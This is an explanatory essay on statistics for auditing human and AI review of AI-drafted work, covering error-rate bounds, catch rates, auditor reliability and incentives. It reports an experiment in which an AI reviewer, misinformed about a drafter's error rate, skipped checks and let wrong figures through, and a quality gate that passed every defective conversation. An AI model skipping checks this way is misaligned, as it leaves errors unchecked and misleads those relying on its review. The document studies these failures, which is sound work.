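If auditors check a random sample of 100 accepted outputs and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 2%, this would happen 13% of the time, and at 3%, just under 5% of the time.

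For any number of clean audits, *n*, the highest compatible error rate, *p*, is the one that satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is very close to *−p*, so

*p ≈ 3 / n*

If *n* audits find no errors, the estimated upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 audits and 1% for 300. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. They advised using it for more than 30 cases. For ten clean audits, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

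Lijo gives an example in which checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Showing that an AI is this reliable would take 352 audited drafts on the same kind of task, with no errors. These would have to be raw drafts, because accepted outputs have already benefited from people's checks.

The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit on the error rate, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. A manager who finds no errors in 30 audited outputs and plans for an error rate of 10% might pay for a lot of unnecessary checking. The paper recommends combining the audit with whatever else is known, such as the error rate on similar work.

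### How many outputs to audit

The same reasoning shows how many audits it takes to have a good chance of finding at least one error. The chance that all *n* audits are clean is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, so

*chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Bodkin and colleagues use this to plan audits, and the table gives their figures, with a row for 1% added.

| Error rate | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
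|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Finding one error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. If 45 audits turn up a single error, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 12%.

These numbers are valid for a random draw from the whole list of outputs, not for a large batch from a few people. The result applies only to the work on the list, so a new AI model or a new kind of task needs a new audit.

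### Getting a catch rate from two audits

An organisation that audits its raw drafts too can calculate the catch rate, *k*, from the two error rates. Suppose auditors find errors in 50 of 500 raw drafts (10%) and in 30 of 500 accepted outputs (6%). The catch rate is

*k = 1 − 6/10 = 40%*

This took 1,000 audits, but the 95% interval still runs from about 7% to 61%. Both error rates are subject to chance, and the catch rate depends on the ratio between them, which is 0.6. A standard way to find the margin is to divide and multiply the ratio by

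*e^(1.96 × √(1/50 − 1/500 + 1/30 − 1/500)) ≈ 1.55*

The ratio could therefore be as low as 0.39 or as high as 0.93, and subtracting these from 1 gives the interval for *k*.

It's better to follow the same drafts through review. The auditors find the 50 wrong drafts among the 500 and check what happened to each. If reviewers corrected 20 of them, the catch rate is still 40%, but the interval narrows to about 28% to 54%. This also takes little more than half the work, because the auditors recheck only the 50 wrong drafts instead of auditing another 500 outputs.

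The organisation should save a copy of each raw draft and have it audited after the reviewer has finished. If the audit came first, an auditor who found an error would have to keep quiet while a colleague approved it. Auditors who find an error should immediately tell whoever is using the output.

Comparing the two error rates only works if people fix wrong drafts rather than dropping them. Suppose people throw away 250 of the 500 drafts, including 20 of the 50 wrong ones, and use the rest unchanged. Of the 250 outputs they use, 30 are wrong, or 12%. The formula then gives a catch rate of 1 − 12/10, or −20%, although people stopped 40% of the errors. The solution is to multiply the 12% by the share of drafts that people used:

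*k = 1 − (12% × 50%) / 10% = 40%*

Reviewers can also introduce new errors, which would make the catch rate look too low. Following individual drafts avoids this problem too, as long as the auditors record whether each original error is still there.

If nobody saved the raw drafts, auditors may still be able to estimate the catch rate from rejected and accepted outputs. Suppose people rejected 100 of 1,000 outputs and accepted the other 900 unchanged. Auditors check all 100 rejected outputs and find that 40 were wrong, then check 100 of the accepted ones and find four errors. Since they checked only a ninth of the accepted outputs, there were probably about 36 errors in all 900, which means people caught about 40 of 76, or 53%. Counting only the four errors the auditors found in accepted outputs would give 40 of 44, or 91%, which is too high because it leaves out errors in the 800 accepted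 outputs they didn't check.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients who test positive are more likely to get a second, definitive test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains this correction, which Begg and Greenes devised. In the example, the estimate depends on just four errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 77%.

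### Sampling more heavily where the stakes are high

A simple random sample may contain very few of the outputs that matter most. Suppose an organisation's staff accepted 10,000 outputs, of which 500 were high-stakes, such as contracts, and the rest were routine. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 high-stakes outputs. The organisation could instead audit 200 of each kind, then weight each group's results by its share of all accepted outputs.

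| | Accepted outputs | Audited | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 500 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 30 |
| Routine | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 16 | 2.2% | 220 |

Each audited high-stakes output represents 2.5 outputs, and each routine one represents 47.5. Multiplying the errors by these weights gives 30 high-stakes errors and 190 routine ones, for an overall rate of 2.2%. Dividing 16 by 400 without the weights would give 4%, nearly twice the right answer. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses the same kind of reweighting in its study of an AI classifier that looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, because its validation sample was drawn unevenly.

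Auditing more high-stakes outputs makes the overall error rate less precise. One more routine error found in the sample would add 47.5 wrong outputs to the estimated total, raising the overall rate by almost half a percentage point. But the organisation now knows that about 6% of its high-stakes outputs are wrong, with a range of roughly 3% to 10%, which is probably more useful than the overall rate.

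Auditors may also want to examine work that looks suspicious, which is a good way to find problems. But these audits can't be reweighted to estimate an overall rate, because nobody knows how likely each output was to be chosen. Bodkin and colleagues recommend selecting some audits at random and reporting them separately from those prompted by warning signs.

### Auditors who miss errors

Even careful auditors miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately read 80 simulated conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One reader flagged defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight conversations flagged by both. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one reader had missed a real defect. The second reader alone would have put the defect rate at 11%, but the two together found a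 rate of about 19%.

An automatic auditor can miss every defect in a sample. The agent's built-in quality gate passed all 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 clean results would suggest that at most 3% of the conversations were defective. But the gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 125 because nobody had connected it to the judge's notes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that never flags anything can't be used to estimate the true defect rate.

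The 3/*n* rule assumes that auditors find every error in the outputs they check. If they find only a share *s* of the errors, the limit on the error rate becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). For example, if auditors who catch 80% of errors check 300 outputs and find no errors, the limit is 1.25% rather than 1%.

Auditors can also call a correct output wrong. Let *a* be the share of outputs they call wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs they call wrong, and *f* the share of right outputs they call wrong. If the true error rate is *p*,

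*a = p × s + (1 − p) × f*

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p = (a − f) / (s − f)*

Suppose auditors call 6% of outputs wrong, find 80% of real errors and wrongly object to 2% of correct outputs. The true error rate is then (6 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 5.1%. If they wrongly object to 5% of correct outputs instead, it is (6 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1.3%. When errors are rare, a small change in the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. At a true rate of about one in 1,000, as in *Counting the Uncounted*, even a very good classifier would produce more false alarms than real cases, which would make the corrected count meaningless.

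In practice, *s* and *f* are also estimates, often from small samples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue came out below zero, because one of the judge's error rates there rested on just three labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 others. Its estimated false alarm rate is therefore about 3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If it called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%, but could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 5%. The researchers include this uncertainty in their intervals.

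The correction is even less reliable if auditors can barely tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close. If an auditor objects to 30% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, a one-point change in *a* moves the estimated error rate by ten points.

Measuring *s* and *f* on a larger sample would help only if the auditor makes the same kinds of mistake on that sample as in the real audit. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a correction based on 48 human-checked items per condition, too few for a precise rate. The paper notes that more items would narrow the interval, but the correction would still require assuming that the checked items resembled the rest.

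The easiest way to avoid most of these problems is to have a second person confirm every error an auditor reports. This brings *f* close to zero, so the error rate is the share of outputs with confirmed errors divided by *s*. If auditors confirm errors in 4% of outputs and normally find 80% of errors, the true rate is about 5%. The organisation can estimate *s* by planting a few errors in the audit sample or having another auditor independently check part of it.

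### Outputs with no agreed right answer

Some outputs have no single correct version. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that defects in code are fairly easy to define, but that reasonable people can disagree about defects in a scientific paper, which may not be found until long after publication.

One option is to have two auditors judge each output separately and to report the error rate as a range. Suppose they check 200 market analyses. Both auditors call eight of them wrong, and they disagree about another 14. The error rate is then between 4% and 11%.

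The auditors should next compare their evidence, because a disagreement often means that one auditor missed something, as it usually did in Zhang and colleagues' study. If nine of the 14 disagreements turn out to be errors that one auditor overlooked, and an auditor withdraws the objection to another two, three are still in dispute and the range narrows to between 8.5% and 10%. Voting or averaging the auditors' scores would hide the difference between a missed error and a real disagreement.

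It also helps to separate the parts of an output that have right answers from those that don't. Two analysts may disagree on whether a company is a good investment, but they should agree on its revenue last year. Auditors can report an error rate for the facts and a disagreement rate for the recommendation. They should write down the rules for separating the two before the audit starts, because otherwise they may record errors as differences of opinion.

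### Auditing what people understand

An audit can also test whether people understood the work they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The auditors would select whole contributions rather than individual pull requests. A contribution could be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains a model. It might include hundreds of code changes by AI agents, and whoever directed the work and accepted the result would have to answer for all of it.

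The auditors would first study the code, results and records without telling the contributors. They would then call a meeting at short notice, to leave little time for cramming, and question the contributors for up to about ninety minutes. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, and would have to disclose anything they had learned since finishing it. The auditors would ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers.

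Contributors would need to understand the design, the software and the process they followed thoroughly, and to know the findings well. They wouldn't have to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field knows. It would be enough for one person in the group to answer each question well. The grade would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap in knowledge could result in a failure, and the company would then have to pause any release that depended on the work until the contributors had fixed the problem.

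A comprehension audit doesn't measure escaped errors. People can fully understand a piece of work and still have made a mistake in it, and under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension. People can also approve correct work that they don't understand, but they would struggle to notice if the next piece were wrong.

Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and both of its worked examples are fictional. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of including a failure if 10% of contributions would fail. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 hours per contribution) and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' training and setup. If all 22 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%. They accept that a lack of failures could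 mean either that people understand their work or that the audits fail to detect when they don't. The pilot could at least test whether auditors agree when they grade separately, with a target of 90% agreement.

### Tracing errors back to their reviews

Organisations find some errors in accepted outputs without an audit, when a customer complains or a program crashes. Chan and colleagues propose tracing these errors back to the review the output received. For each AI output in a random sample, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review they did and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were, and whether people found them during review, after review or once the output was in use.

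These records are important for outputs without known errors too. Suppose people review 900 of 1,000 outputs and later find errors in 40 of the reviewed outputs (4.4%) and 10 of the other 100 (10%). Records for only the 50 outputs with errors could make review look useless, because 40 of those outputs had been reviewed. Even the full comparison may be unfair to the reviewers, since people often review the riskiest work most.

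Tracing also reveals problems late. Suppose each month's work contains 20 escaped errors, and people discover half of them within three months and nearly all within a year. At the end of December, the records would contain about 20 errors from January's work but only about ten from September's, so quality would seem to have improved when nothing had changed. Comparing outputs of the same age, for example by counting the errors discovered within three months of use, avoids this problem. But each result then takes three months, so a team that stopped checking properly in September would let errors through all autumn before the count revealed it.

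Some errors are never discovered. People notice a crash quickly, but a slightly wrong figure in a report may mislead them for years without anyone tracing the problem to it. Chan and colleagues add that existing ways of finding errors may work better on human mistakes than on AI ones, which would make AI work look better than it is. A random audit avoids both problems if the auditors know what to look for, because they also check outputs that haven't caused any trouble.

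### Whether people check more when they have to answer for it

Audits might also reduce errors by making people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues expect this, citing experiments from the 1990s by Mosier and others. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two studies in which students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check that it was correct, and they made significantly fewer errors related to it.

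But people who feel accountable may simply be more conscientious, and might have checked just as much without any prompting. Their account of the pilot study, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, supports this doubt. The researchers had deliberately varied how accountable they made the pilots, and this had no significant effect on performance. The link with checking appeared only when they later compared pilots according to how accountable they said they felt. The study is therefore good evidence that pilots who feel accountable check more, but not that an employer can make them check more by announcing an audit. (The pilots also tended to "remember" signals that had never appeared, so an auditor who asks people how they reached a decision should compare their answers with the records.)

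More recent experiments also have mixed results. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than those who received only general information, but participants who were reminded that they were responsible for the decision did not.

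Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes reminding people that they are responsible from telling them they will have to explain themselves. Wilkins told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after playing a computer game with an automated partner, and told the others that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but they didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins didn't measure checking, so this is only weak evidence about audits.

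People at work describe checking more when they expect a challenge. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a sales and marketing lead described researching AI output that seemed "quite correct" so they could defend it. Working with a colleague may have a similar effect. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) reports that programmers felt more responsible for understanding AI suggestions when they worked with another person, and included less AI-generated code in their work. They may have checked the AI's code more carefully or written more themselves. But in an earlier flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

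An organisation with 20 teams could test the effect on its own staff. It could tell every team that it audits accepted outputs, and tell ten randomly chosen teams that they will also have to explain some of their outputs in person. Auditors who don't know which teams were told this would then compare the escaped-error rates. They should repeat the comparison after a few months because, as Wilkins points out, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

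## Combining the measures and judging the gap

An organisation that uses several of these methods will often get figures that seem to contradict one another. Take an invented team of 40 people who send clients 2,000 AI-drafted reports a month. A report is wrong if it contains a factual error that the client would send back, and to keep the arithmetic simple, no report contains more than one. The team has four results:

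- In a survey, 34 of the 40 people (85%) answered that they check their reports before sending them.
- People accepted 1,960 of last month's 2,000 drafts (98%), according to the log.
- Over the two months before that, the manager planted 60 errors, and people caught 27 of them (45%).
- Auditors thoroughly re-checked 300 of the 1,960 accepted reports, chosen at random, and found 15 wrong (5%).

A manager could use the survey to argue that nearly everyone checks, or the log to argue that hardly anyone does.

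### Reconciling the four results

The audit is the best place to start, because it measures the AI's own errors in reports that people used. If 5% of the 1,960 accepted reports are wrong, that is about 98 reports. The 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.2%, or 59 to 160 reports.

The log is consistent with the 45% catch rate from the planted-error test once edits are counted as well as rejections. People rejected 40 drafts and edited 80 of the drafts they accepted, while 98 errors escaped. They therefore caught at most 120 of 218 errors, or 55%. If rejecting a draft were the only way to stop an error, that limit would fall to 40 of 138, or 29%, well below 45%.

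To replace this limit with an estimate, someone reads all 120 rejected or edited drafts. They find that 18 of the rejected drafts and 32 of the edited ones contained a real error, which the person had refused or fixed. In the other 70, people had reworded a correct draft or turned it down for some other reason. So people caught 50 errors and missed about 98:

*k = 50 / (50 + 98) = 34%*

If 59 errors escaped, the catch rate would be 46%, and if 160 escaped, it would be 24%. The AI's error rate, *q*, is 148 out of 2,000, or 7.4%, with a range of 5.5% to 10.5%.

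People therefore seem to have caught 45% of the planted errors but only 34% of the real ones. The planted errors may have been easier to catch, or people may have looked harder because they knew about the test. The difference could also be chance, since the interval for the planted errors is 33% to 58%, which includes 34%. Using the planted errors alone, Mills's formula would have given 50 × 60 / 27 = 111 real errors, of which 61 escaped, while the audit suggests that 98 escaped.

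The survey result is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the others. For coverage, the team uses its logs, which show that someone opened the source file for 1,040 of the 2,000 drafts (52%). The manager then asks about a random 80 of the remaining 960. People can produce evidence of a check for 12 of these and say they checked another 28 but have no evidence. Scaling these results up to all 960 drafts gives total coverage of 59% if only checks with evidence count, and 76% if the checks without evidence count too. Allowing for the small sample widens the range to 56–81%.

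If people check wrong drafts about as often as right ones, most of the gap is explained. On that assumption, they checked between 59% and 76% of the wrong drafts but stopped only 34% of the errors, so a check stopped roughly half of the errors it could have stopped. Of the 98 errors that escaped, between 36 and 60 were in reports that nobody checked, and the other 38 to 62 were missed by a check. The survey respondents could have been honest in the answers that produced the 85% figure.

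These estimates assume that the auditors find every error and that the reports are independent. If the auditors find only 90% of errors, about 109 escaped rather than 98, and the catch rate falls to 31%. If a handful of people wrote most of the wrong reports, the ranges should be wider.

### When another minute of checking pays

Whether 98 escaped errors a month is too many depends on how much time they waste later and how long it would take to find them. Lijo's model, published in October 2026, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and repairing it takes *R* minutes. Missing it adds *c* minutes later on. Both *c* and *R* are times here, not the coverage and the log rejection rate they stand for elsewhere.

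The first minute of checking has roughly a *q*/κ chance of finding an error, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is worth spending if the expected saving is more than one minute, which means that

*q > κ / (c − R)*

The right-hand side is the *break-even error rate*. With κ at 5 minutes, *c* at 600 and *R* at 10, it is 5/590, or about 0.85%. People should check the AI's drafts only if it is wrong more often than that.

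Factories have used a similar rule for decades. In 1986, the quality expert W. E. Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). If the share of defective pieces is below this ratio, inspecting every piece costs more than it saves. Deming's rule treats the cost of inspecting a piece as fixed, whereas in Lijo's model the checker also decides how long to look.

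The best time to spend on each draft is κ × ln(*q* / break-even rate). Each minute of looking without finding anything makes it less likely that the draft still contains an error. Once that chance has fallen to 0.85%, another minute isn't worth it. The checker therefore stops at the same point whether the AI started out wrong 30% of the time or 1% of the time:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Drafts with an escaped error |
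|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better AI saves a well-informed checker time but doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Making errors easier to find, for example by putting the source next to each figure, is a more reliable way to reduce escaped errors. Halving κ to 2.5 minutes would halve the escape rate to 0.42%.

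### Applying the model to the team

Suppose Lijo's three costs apply to the invented team. At an error rate of 7.4%, its members should spend about 10.8 minutes checking each report, and about 17 errors a month would escape instead of 98. The team's 34% catch rate corresponds to only about two minutes per report in the model. The extra checking would take the team about 290 hours a month, but stopping 81 more errors would save about 800 hours, so the gap is clearly too large under these assumptions.

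If a missed error wastes only an hour, however, the break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%. The AI's error rate is below that, so the team would do better not to check at all. Since nobody is likely to know *c* precisely, it helps to work backwards from the present escape rate of 4.9%, which would be about right if *c* were 10 + 5/0.049, or 112 minutes. The audit's range for escaped errors gives values of *c* between 73 and 180 minutes. A manager who doesn't know *c* may still be sure that it's more than three hours, in which case the team isn't checking enough.

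The answer will also differ between reports. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for reviewing individual fields in a document, which allows for reviewers who miss errors. Reviewing a field pays if

*chance of error > chance of error after review + cost of review / cost of an error*

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and leaves 1% of reports wrong. If a wrong report wastes 600 minutes, review saves time when the AI's error rate is above 1% + 10/600, or 2.7%. If a wrong report wastes 60 minutes, that threshold rises to 17.7%. A team whose AI is wrong 7.4% of the time should review the first kind of report but not the second.

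*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, applies similar reasoning to the choice of task. Reviewing every output is practical when checking takes much less effort than producing, as when an AI copies fields out of documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision, as in work that depends heavily on judgement.

A backlog also raises the threshold, because time spent on one report delays the others. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, congestion leads reviewers to skip more drafts and spend less time on the rest. If the delays double the cost of each minute, Lijo's threshold rises from 0.85% to about 1.7%. A team that measures its coverage in a quiet month may therefore overestimate its coverage in busy months.

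A team that wants to stop checking has to show that its AI's error rate is below the break-even rate. For a break-even rate of 0.85%, that takes 352 clean audits of raw drafts, as in Lijo's example. At an error rate of 7.4%, the invented team's auditors would typically find an error within the first 14 audits.

### What the model assumes

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| A draft has at most one error that matters. | One check can find several errors, so checking may be worth more than the formula implies. |
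| If an error is there, the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the checker has already looked. | The best checking time no longer follows the formula, and the escape rate drifts as the AI changes. |
| Repaired drafts are correct. | More errors escape than the model predicts. |
| The checker minimises total expected minutes, including the later cost of missed errors. | A checker who ignores costs that fall on others will check too little. |
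| The checker decides in advance how long to look and doesn't stop at the first error. | Escapes are 0.84% when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time, so a better AI lets slightly more through. |

The model also leaves out false alarms, which add time without stopping errors. It assumes that κ doesn't depend on how common errors are, which is doubtful for people. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer. In one experiment they missed more than half when only 10% of the items were positive. If a better AI makes its remaining errors take twice as long to find, the break-even rate doubles and the share of drafts with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 1.7%, so the better AI would produce worse reports even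 with a sensible checker.

The checker also has to know the AI's error rate. Suppose the true rate is above 8.5% and the checker believes it is ten times lower. By Lijo's formula, the checker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but actually loses 33.5 once the extra missed errors are counted. A checker who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes, so it's much safer to trust the AI too little than too much. This result depends less on the assumed pattern of detection than the constant escape rate does. When Lijo simulated two other patterns, over-trust never made the work slower and never reduced the errors that escaped.

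Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion with a different model, in which people divide limited effort among projects. If people overestimate the AI, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined results worse. If they underestimate it, the combined results still improve as the AI does, but more slowly.

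### The test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-drafted briefs of nine figures against company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

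When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common, as the model predicts. But the change was abrupt, and in 96% of the 120 reviews it looked up either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up every figure in just over half, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. The search model predicts a gradual increase. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* predicts sudden switches between checking and not checking, but in that model the switches come from small differences in the worker's or the AI's ability.

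When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they actually were, the reviewer looked up about 7 fewer of the 9 figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but each missed error lost 600 minutes, an average of 135 minutes per brief. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a missed error lost less than about 95 minutes.

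Warning the reviewer barely helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo gave the same false error rate of 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. A wrong figure remained in 17.5% of the briefs. An organisation that relies on an AI reviewer should probably focus on giving it an accurate error rate rather than warning it about an inaccurate one.

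The test is not direct evidence about people, who are rarely given a set penalty for missing an error and may be tired or in a hurry. It also couldn't show whether the escape rate stays constant, because making all nine lookups always exposed the planted error.

The same project includes a case where checking was a waste. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. For 20 of these, Lijo had Sonnet review the draft without any information about Haiku's record. It checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. With 140 clean briefs, the error rate is probably below 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which a full check pays, so the review could have been skipped. (The 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, which makes this evidence somewhat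 weaker than it looks.)

### Rare disasters

A team's estimate of the average time lost to a missed error can leave out rare disasters. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 missed errors waste 100 minutes each, but one wastes a million. The average is then 1,100 minutes. A team that has dealt with a few dozen missed errors has probably never seen the million-minute one, so it will set *c* at 100 and calculate a break-even rate of 5.6%, when the correct rate is 0.46%.

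An organisation may also want to avoid a disaster more than its average cost suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) accounts for this by adding a term to the loss that grows with the square of the error, because large errors can lead to lawsuits, safety incidents and cascades of rework. For example, an AI system that is always off by 1 has the same average error as one that is right nine times in ten and off by 10 the rest of the time. If the loss equals the error plus its square, the first system's average loss is 2 per use and the second's is 11.

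One reply is that even a terrible error does finite harm, so it calls for a stricter threshold rather than ruling one out. *We Fixed the Scorer First* originally argued that no improvement in the error rate could justify publishing comments automatically, because publishing a wrong comment is so much worse than sending one to a reviewer. A critic pointed out that this holds only if the harm is infinite. If publishing wrongly is 10,000 times as bad, an error rate 10,000 times lower gives the same expected harm. Even the harm from deleting data depends on whether there are backups. The paper accepted the criticism and replaced the argument with a rule that final responsibility must lie with a person or a recorded override, regardless of how much harm an error would do.

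I think the reply is right in principle, but the objection still largely holds in practice. If a missed error causes a loss of 60,000 minutes, the break-even rate is about 0.008%, and showing that an AI is below it would take around 36,000 clean audits. At 2,000 reports a month, the invented team would have to audit every report for a year and a half. By then it would probably have switched to a different AI and have to start again. So for the most serious errors, people should keep checking and also try to reduce *c*, for example with backups, delays before an action takes effect, and ways to undo it.

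### Costs that fall on someone else

Lijo's model counts all the time lost to a missed error, whoever loses it, but real checkers may not. If a missed error wastes 600 minutes across everyone involved but only 60 for the person who sent the report, that person's break-even error rate is 10% rather than 0.85%. With an AI that is wrong 7.4% of the time, they save themselves time by checking nothing, even though their employer loses a lot of time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* shows that this can happen without bias or misunderstanding, because workers and institutions weigh the consequences differently.

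The same problem can arise between a company and everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies gain from using unchecked AI output right away, while much of the risk falls on society later. They propose making companies bear the expected cost of the harm through liability rules and compulsory insurance or capital requirements, which would bring the company's *c* closer to the true one. But insurers would need standard incident reports and records of what the AI did to set sensible prices, and Catalini and colleagues accept that the largest risks may be uninsurable. Their argument is theoretical, so we can't tell from it how many errors such rules would prevent.

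A company's natural remedy is to pay people for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a thorough check takes effort that a reviewer values at £1, and the company pays only for correct reports. If the AI is wrong once in 100 reports, a check changes the result only once in 100 times, so the company must pay £100 per correct report to make checking worth the effort. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000, the payment rises to £1,000. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Bastani and Cachon, who find that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

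Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that every payment scheme based only on accuracy eventually runs into this problem. Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for correcting them. If the company plants an error in 5% of reports and pays £20 for each one corrected, a thorough check earns £1 on average, however good the AI is. The proof assumes that reviewers know the odds and respond rationally to them. The bonus also makes the planted-error catch rate less useful as a measurement, because reviewers are paid to raise it.

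### Once the measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) traces the idea to Goodhart in 1984 and credits Campbell in 1979 with a similar law about social systems under pressure. In a recent example, Amazon employees reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. According to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026), Amazon had apparently told them the figures wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but some worried that managers were watching anyway. Promising not to use a number against people may therefore not stop them from inflating it if everyone can see the ranking.

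Measures of checking are just as easy to inflate. If a manager wants more edits, people can change a comma in every report. If the target is the share of reports with an opened source, they can open the source and leave it in a background window, which also inflates reading time. A reviewer paid for catching errors can reject anything doubtful, unless needless rejections count against them. People can also distort an audit by arguing that an error was a matter of opinion or by keeping the hardest reports out of the sample.

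Suppose the invented team's manager sets a target of opening the source for 90% of reports, and three months later the logged rate is 91%. If the extra openings are real checks, as good as the old ones, the number of errors people catch should rise from 50 a month to between 60 and 77. If it stays at 50 and the AI hasn't improved, people are probably opening files without reading them. The audit would be less useful here because, even if the extra checks are real, escaped errors should fall only from 98 to between 71 and 88, a change too small for a sample of 300 to detect reliably.

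It's sensible to keep at least one measure that nobody has a reason to inflate. The random audit is the best candidate, because the easiest way to improve its result is to send out fewer wrong reports. The auditors shouldn't work for the manager whose team they audit, and the organisation should publish results for the whole team rather than rank individuals. Logs are most useful for finding out why the audit result changed and least useful as targets. If the organisation pays bonuses for catching planted errors, it should measure the catch rate from real errors instead.

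### How often to repeat the measurement

The team can count rejections and edits every month, since the log records them automatically and someone only has to read 120 drafts. Auditing 100 reports a month is better than auditing 300 in one month and none in the next two, because it covers busy periods and gives people no reason to be careful only in the audit month. But the team will be able to see only large changes from one quarter to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escaped-error rate from 5% to 3%, it would need about 1,500 audits before the change and 1,500 after.

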